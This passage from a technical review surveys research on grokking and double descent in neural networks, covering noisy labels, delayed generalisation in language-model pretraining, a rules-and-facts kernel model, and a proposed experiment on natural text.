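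With ordinary starting weights, 10,000 images and 1,000 epochs, both the delay and the warning signs disappeared. Because all three settings changed together, the comparison does not show which mattered. Kumar and colleagues had removed the delay by lowering the output scale while keeping the large starting weights, so the small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The test on noisy labels is cleaner because only the share of wrong labels changed. Chou and colleagues repeated Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNet18 experiment with 0%, 10% or 20% wrong labels. With wrong labels, probe accuracy stopped rising while test accuracy fell, and the critical dimension increased. The 0% condition showed no second descent and no warning signs.

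These signs explain the fall in test accuracy better than the recovery. During the recovery, similarities between representations matched the noisy training labels more closely than the true ones. If wrong labels had increasingly driven the last layer, test accuracy should have kept falling, but it rose.

Wrong labels also occur outside these experiments, in data sets that people label by hand. However, Stephenson and Lee saw no second descent when fewer than about 2.5% of labels were wrong, so many ordinary data sets may have too few wrong labels to show one.

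### The argument that these effects are rare in practice

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* describes double descent and grokking as edge cases, effects that defy expectations but seldom matter in practical use. Double descent over model size tends to disappear with suitable regularisation or early stopping, and it generally does not appear as language models or image transformers get larger.

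Grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic data sets and becomes less extreme as the data sets grow. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by making the starting weights much larger. The paper cites Dziri and colleagues (2024), who looked for grokking in a more realistic setting and did not find it. It also notes that the jump looks sudden partly because performance is measured by accuracy, and that loss curves look less remarkable.

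The paper argues that studying edge cases can still be useful for testing theories that apply widely. Two equally accurate explanations of grokking may differ in whether they help people train other networks. By this standard, Prieto and colleagues' account does well because it identified a numerical problem in the softmax and led to a more stable replacement, while an equation that only reproduces the grokking curve does badly. The paper recommends that researchers register predictions before running experiments and put more effort into reconciling rival explanations.

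Its evidence on double descent concerns model size more than training time. Large language models see most of their training text about once, so they may never reach the stage at which a second descent could begin. The absence of a bump in test error is also weak evidence that patterns are not competing, because two groups of features can be learned at different speeds without producing a bump if the difference is small enough. Whether these effects matter in practice is a separate question from whether the mechanism behind them is general, and answering the second question requires evidence from other data.

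### A second descent without added label noise

*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* reports a second descent on data with no wrong labels added. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to estimate a jet's momentum at right angles to the beam, using the tracks its particles leave in a detector. A jet is a narrow spray of particles. The networks had widths from 4 to 2,048 and were trained on 40,000 simulated jets for up to 4,000 epochs.

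With enough width and training, the networks fitted the training jets almost perfectly. Test loss fell, rose and fell again, but it was no lower after the second descent than at the first minimum, so stopping training at that minimum would not have made test loss worse.

The targets may still have contained something like label noise. Only charged particles leave tracks, so a network has to estimate how much momentum the neutral particles carry, and part of that is unpredictable. The experiment extends double descent to a new kind of data, but not to ordinary training, because the researchers used thousands of epochs and no weight decay.

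In the paper's separate test of early stopping, the researchers trained networks of many sizes to sort simulated collisions into types and kept each network's best checkpoint. With 3,000 collisions, larger networks simply did better. With 150,000, test loss still peaked near the size at which networks could first fit the data, and networks with up to a billion weights did best. Early stopping therefore does not always remove double descent over model size. The larger experiment also used networks with 16 layers instead of three, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference.

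### Delays in a large language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the model's original training. For each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge), they used 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 test questions.

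They counted a sample as memorised from the checkpoint where its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then gave it the test questions. The model memorised different samples at different times, and there was no single delay for the whole data set.

Li and colleagues then grouped the training samples by when the model memorised them and the test questions by when its answers became reliably correct, and paired groups with similar content. In the four pairs from mathematics that they show, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching text had levelled off, which they call local grokking. The delay was longer for text that the model memorised later.

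Part of this result comes from the grouping itself. If researchers select questions that the model starts to answer reliably at a certain checkpoint, accuracy on those questions is bound to rise sharply around then. Li and colleagues also concentrated on text that the model had memorised early, which leaves more room for a delay. The timing of the jumps relative to the matching text is still informative, but how informative depends on how well the questions and text are paired.

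Low loss is also a doubtful sign of memorising here, because the model saw most samples about once and its loss on a sample could level off before it had seen that sample. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this low loss comes from combining what the model has learned elsewhere, which many researchers would call generalisation. If it is generalisation, the experiment compares predicting text with answering questions about similar material, and answering questions may simply be harder.

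Li and colleagues also tracked which experts processed each sample. After the loss had levelled off, related samples took increasingly similar routes through the model, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. The model was therefore still reorganising its processing. Both measures correlated strongly with test performance, but with ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training will tend to correlate.

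### Delays in learning grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the delays in OLMoE come from its original training. They tested checkpoints without fine-tuning and compared examples covered in the training text to those that were not.

They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

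For each pair, they identified the shortest phrases that contain the contrast, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text. The lag is the number of training steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed ones. To check whether an arbitrary split would produce a similar lag, they also split the pairs at random 1,000 times. The table gives the results for the model with 60 million weights, which they trained from three random seeds.

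| Grammatical contrast | Lag in steps | Seeds with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| "this sketch" / "this sketches" | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| A second set on determiners and nouns | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| "Paula references" / "Paula reference" | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| "students perform" / "student perform" | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| "The mushroom went" / "The mushroom gone" | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is soon to" / "There is willing to" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

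The other two model sizes generally showed lags too. These six contrasts come from a collection of 67. Muckatira and colleagues excluded the others mostly because the models learned them too early or never reached 80% on them, or because the contrasts had too few exposed examples. None of these criteria required a lag, so five out of six is a fair result for contrasts of medium difficulty, but it may not hold for the rest.

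Word frequency could explain some of the lag. A phrase is more likely to appear in the training text if its words are common, and models learn common words sooner. Random divisions rule out chance differences between the groups, but not systematic differences such as this. Muckatira and colleagues cite a study in which word frequency had little effect on grammatical tasks, but that study tested fully trained models, and these models had barely begun training.

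Another difficulty is that a pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears after the model has started to judge the pair correctly. Unexposed pairs also may not be entirely new to the model, because it has been trained on other sentences that follow the same grammatical rule.

The effect is much milder than grokking. Accuracy on both groups of pairs rises within the first 2,000 steps, with no long period in which training accuracy is near-perfect and accuracy elsewhere is at chance. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a language model can handle familiar wordings before it applies the same rule to other wordings.

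### Why varied data may shorten the wait

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why long delays might be unusual in natural text. The researchers took transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer and trained them on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two facts. For instance, to work out when Barack's wife was born, a network has to identify Michelle and then recall her date of birth. The researchers left 2,000 of the facts out of all the two-fact questions in training, then tested the networks on two-fact questions that involved those facts.

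The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. It took another 200,000 to identify the middle person reliably in the new combinations, and its answers became stable only after a million. When He and colleagues added training questions that used the left-out facts in both positions, the network answered the test questions within 300,000 steps. It still used the middle person to reach its answers in the same way, and it transferred equally well to new facts. Sparse data had therefore caused the long delay.

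When questions that used the left-out facts only in the second position were added, test accuracy again rose late, as in grokking. This time the network reached its answers without identifying the middle person, and it later failed to combine new facts with old ones. We therefore can't tell what a network has learned from a late rise in accuracy alone. This evidence comes only from invented facts and one unusual kind of transformer.

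Networks that grok may sometimes end up with better representations. In an exploratory test, Chou and colleagues froze networks that had learned addition and trained a probe on each to do subtraction. The probe did better on networks that had grokked than on networks that had learned addition without a delay. But the two groups also differed in output scale, learning rate and, in one of the two designs, amount of data, so the delay itself may not be the cause of the better results.

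### Rules with exceptions

Grokking experiments use tasks in which a rule covers every example, but natural data contain exceptions. A language model has to learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also memorise that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task that requires both.

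Each input x is a list of d random numbers. For most training examples, the label follows the rule sign(w·x), where w is a fixed list of weights. The remaining share ε are facts, whose labels are +1 or −1 at random. Nothing marks which examples are facts, so during training they are the same as label noise. They differ from noise in how Farné and colleagues score the network, which is by testing both whether it applies the rule to new inputs and whether it returns each fact's training label.

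A linear model cannot both learn the rule and store the facts well. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and ε is 0.2, which makes 200 of them facts. About 100 of these will agree with the rule by chance, so a model that has learned the rule perfectly gets the other 100 wrong. It can store those only by moving away from the rule.

A kernel method has more room. Its measure of similarity between two inputs might be

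K(ρ) = μ₁² ρ + μ⋆² ρ², with ρ = x·x′/d

For an input compared with itself, ρ is about 1. For two different inputs with 10,000 values each, ρ is typically about 0.01 in size, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The second term is therefore large for a stored example and negligible for other inputs. The model can use it to correct its answer for one fact with almost no effect on new inputs, while the first term represents the rule.

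The balance between the two terms matters. Regularisation of strength λ works by adding λ to each training example's similarity with itself, and the second term adds μ⋆² in the same place. When the model minimises squared error, it learns the rule best if

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With μ₁ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.45. If μ⋆² is also 1.45, the model stores every fact and learns the rule as well as this method allows, without regularisation. If μ⋆² is smaller, the best λ is above zero and the model forgets some facts. If μ⋆² is larger, the model learns the rule less well. In one example with 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input value, the right balance gives perfect recall of the facts and an error of 20.8% on new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method for learning the rule.

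Davies and colleagues' equations assume that memorising and generalising compete. In the rules-and-facts model, they compete only when the model lacks a separate component for storage or gives it the wrong weight. This component may also explain why memorised wrong labels can do so little harm. But the theory describes models at the end of training, so it does not predict which pattern they learn first.

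Farné and colleagues tried the task on photographs from CIFAR-10. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were automobiles with random labels, and the rest were cats and dogs with their true labels. The researchers froze each network's representation and refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. With a random, untrained representation, the last layer that best distinguished cats from dogs failed to reproduce many of the automobile labels. When they used the representation that a four-layer network had learned, the last layer that was best on cats and dogs also reproduced every automobile label.

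The photographs make the task easier in one respect, because a network that recognises automobiles can keep their labels apart from its rule for cats and dogs. It could not do this if the exceptions were themselves cats and dogs. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a network must give up stored answers to generalise well. It also complicates the role of weight decay, because erasing stored answers is harmless in modular arithmetic but harmful when the network needs some of them.

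### A decisive experiment on natural text

The grammar experiment would be more conclusive if researchers controlled which phrases a model sees. They could collect several thousand phrases such as "this sketch", choose half at random, and delete every training passage that contains one. The individual words would still appear elsewhere. Because the choice is random, the two halves would be equally common and equally difficult on average, so a lag between them would come from exposure to the phrases.

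To find out whether memorising holds the rule back, researchers could train a second model on the same text plus extra copies of the passages with the remaining phrases. The copies would speed up memorising without removing any examples of the rule. Researchers should compare the models after training on the same amount of the original text. If the second model learns the deleted phrases later, memorising has slowed the rule down, as expected if easy patterns block harder ones. If both models learn them at the same time, the two patterns probably develop independently, as in Davies and colleagues' equations. If the second model learns them earlier, the result would be ambiguous, because the copies also give it more practice.

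Researchers could then repeat the comparison with several ordinary strengths of weight decay and also test irregular forms such as "went". If stronger weight decay helps the model with the deleted phrases but makes it forget irregular forms, rules and stored answers also compete for the same weights when a model trains on natural text. If the model learns the deleted phrases sooner and keeps the irregular forms, it can favour a rule without losing the exceptions. If neither the extra copies nor weight decay changes the lag, the competition seen in arithmetic tables is probably not what delays generalisation in language models.
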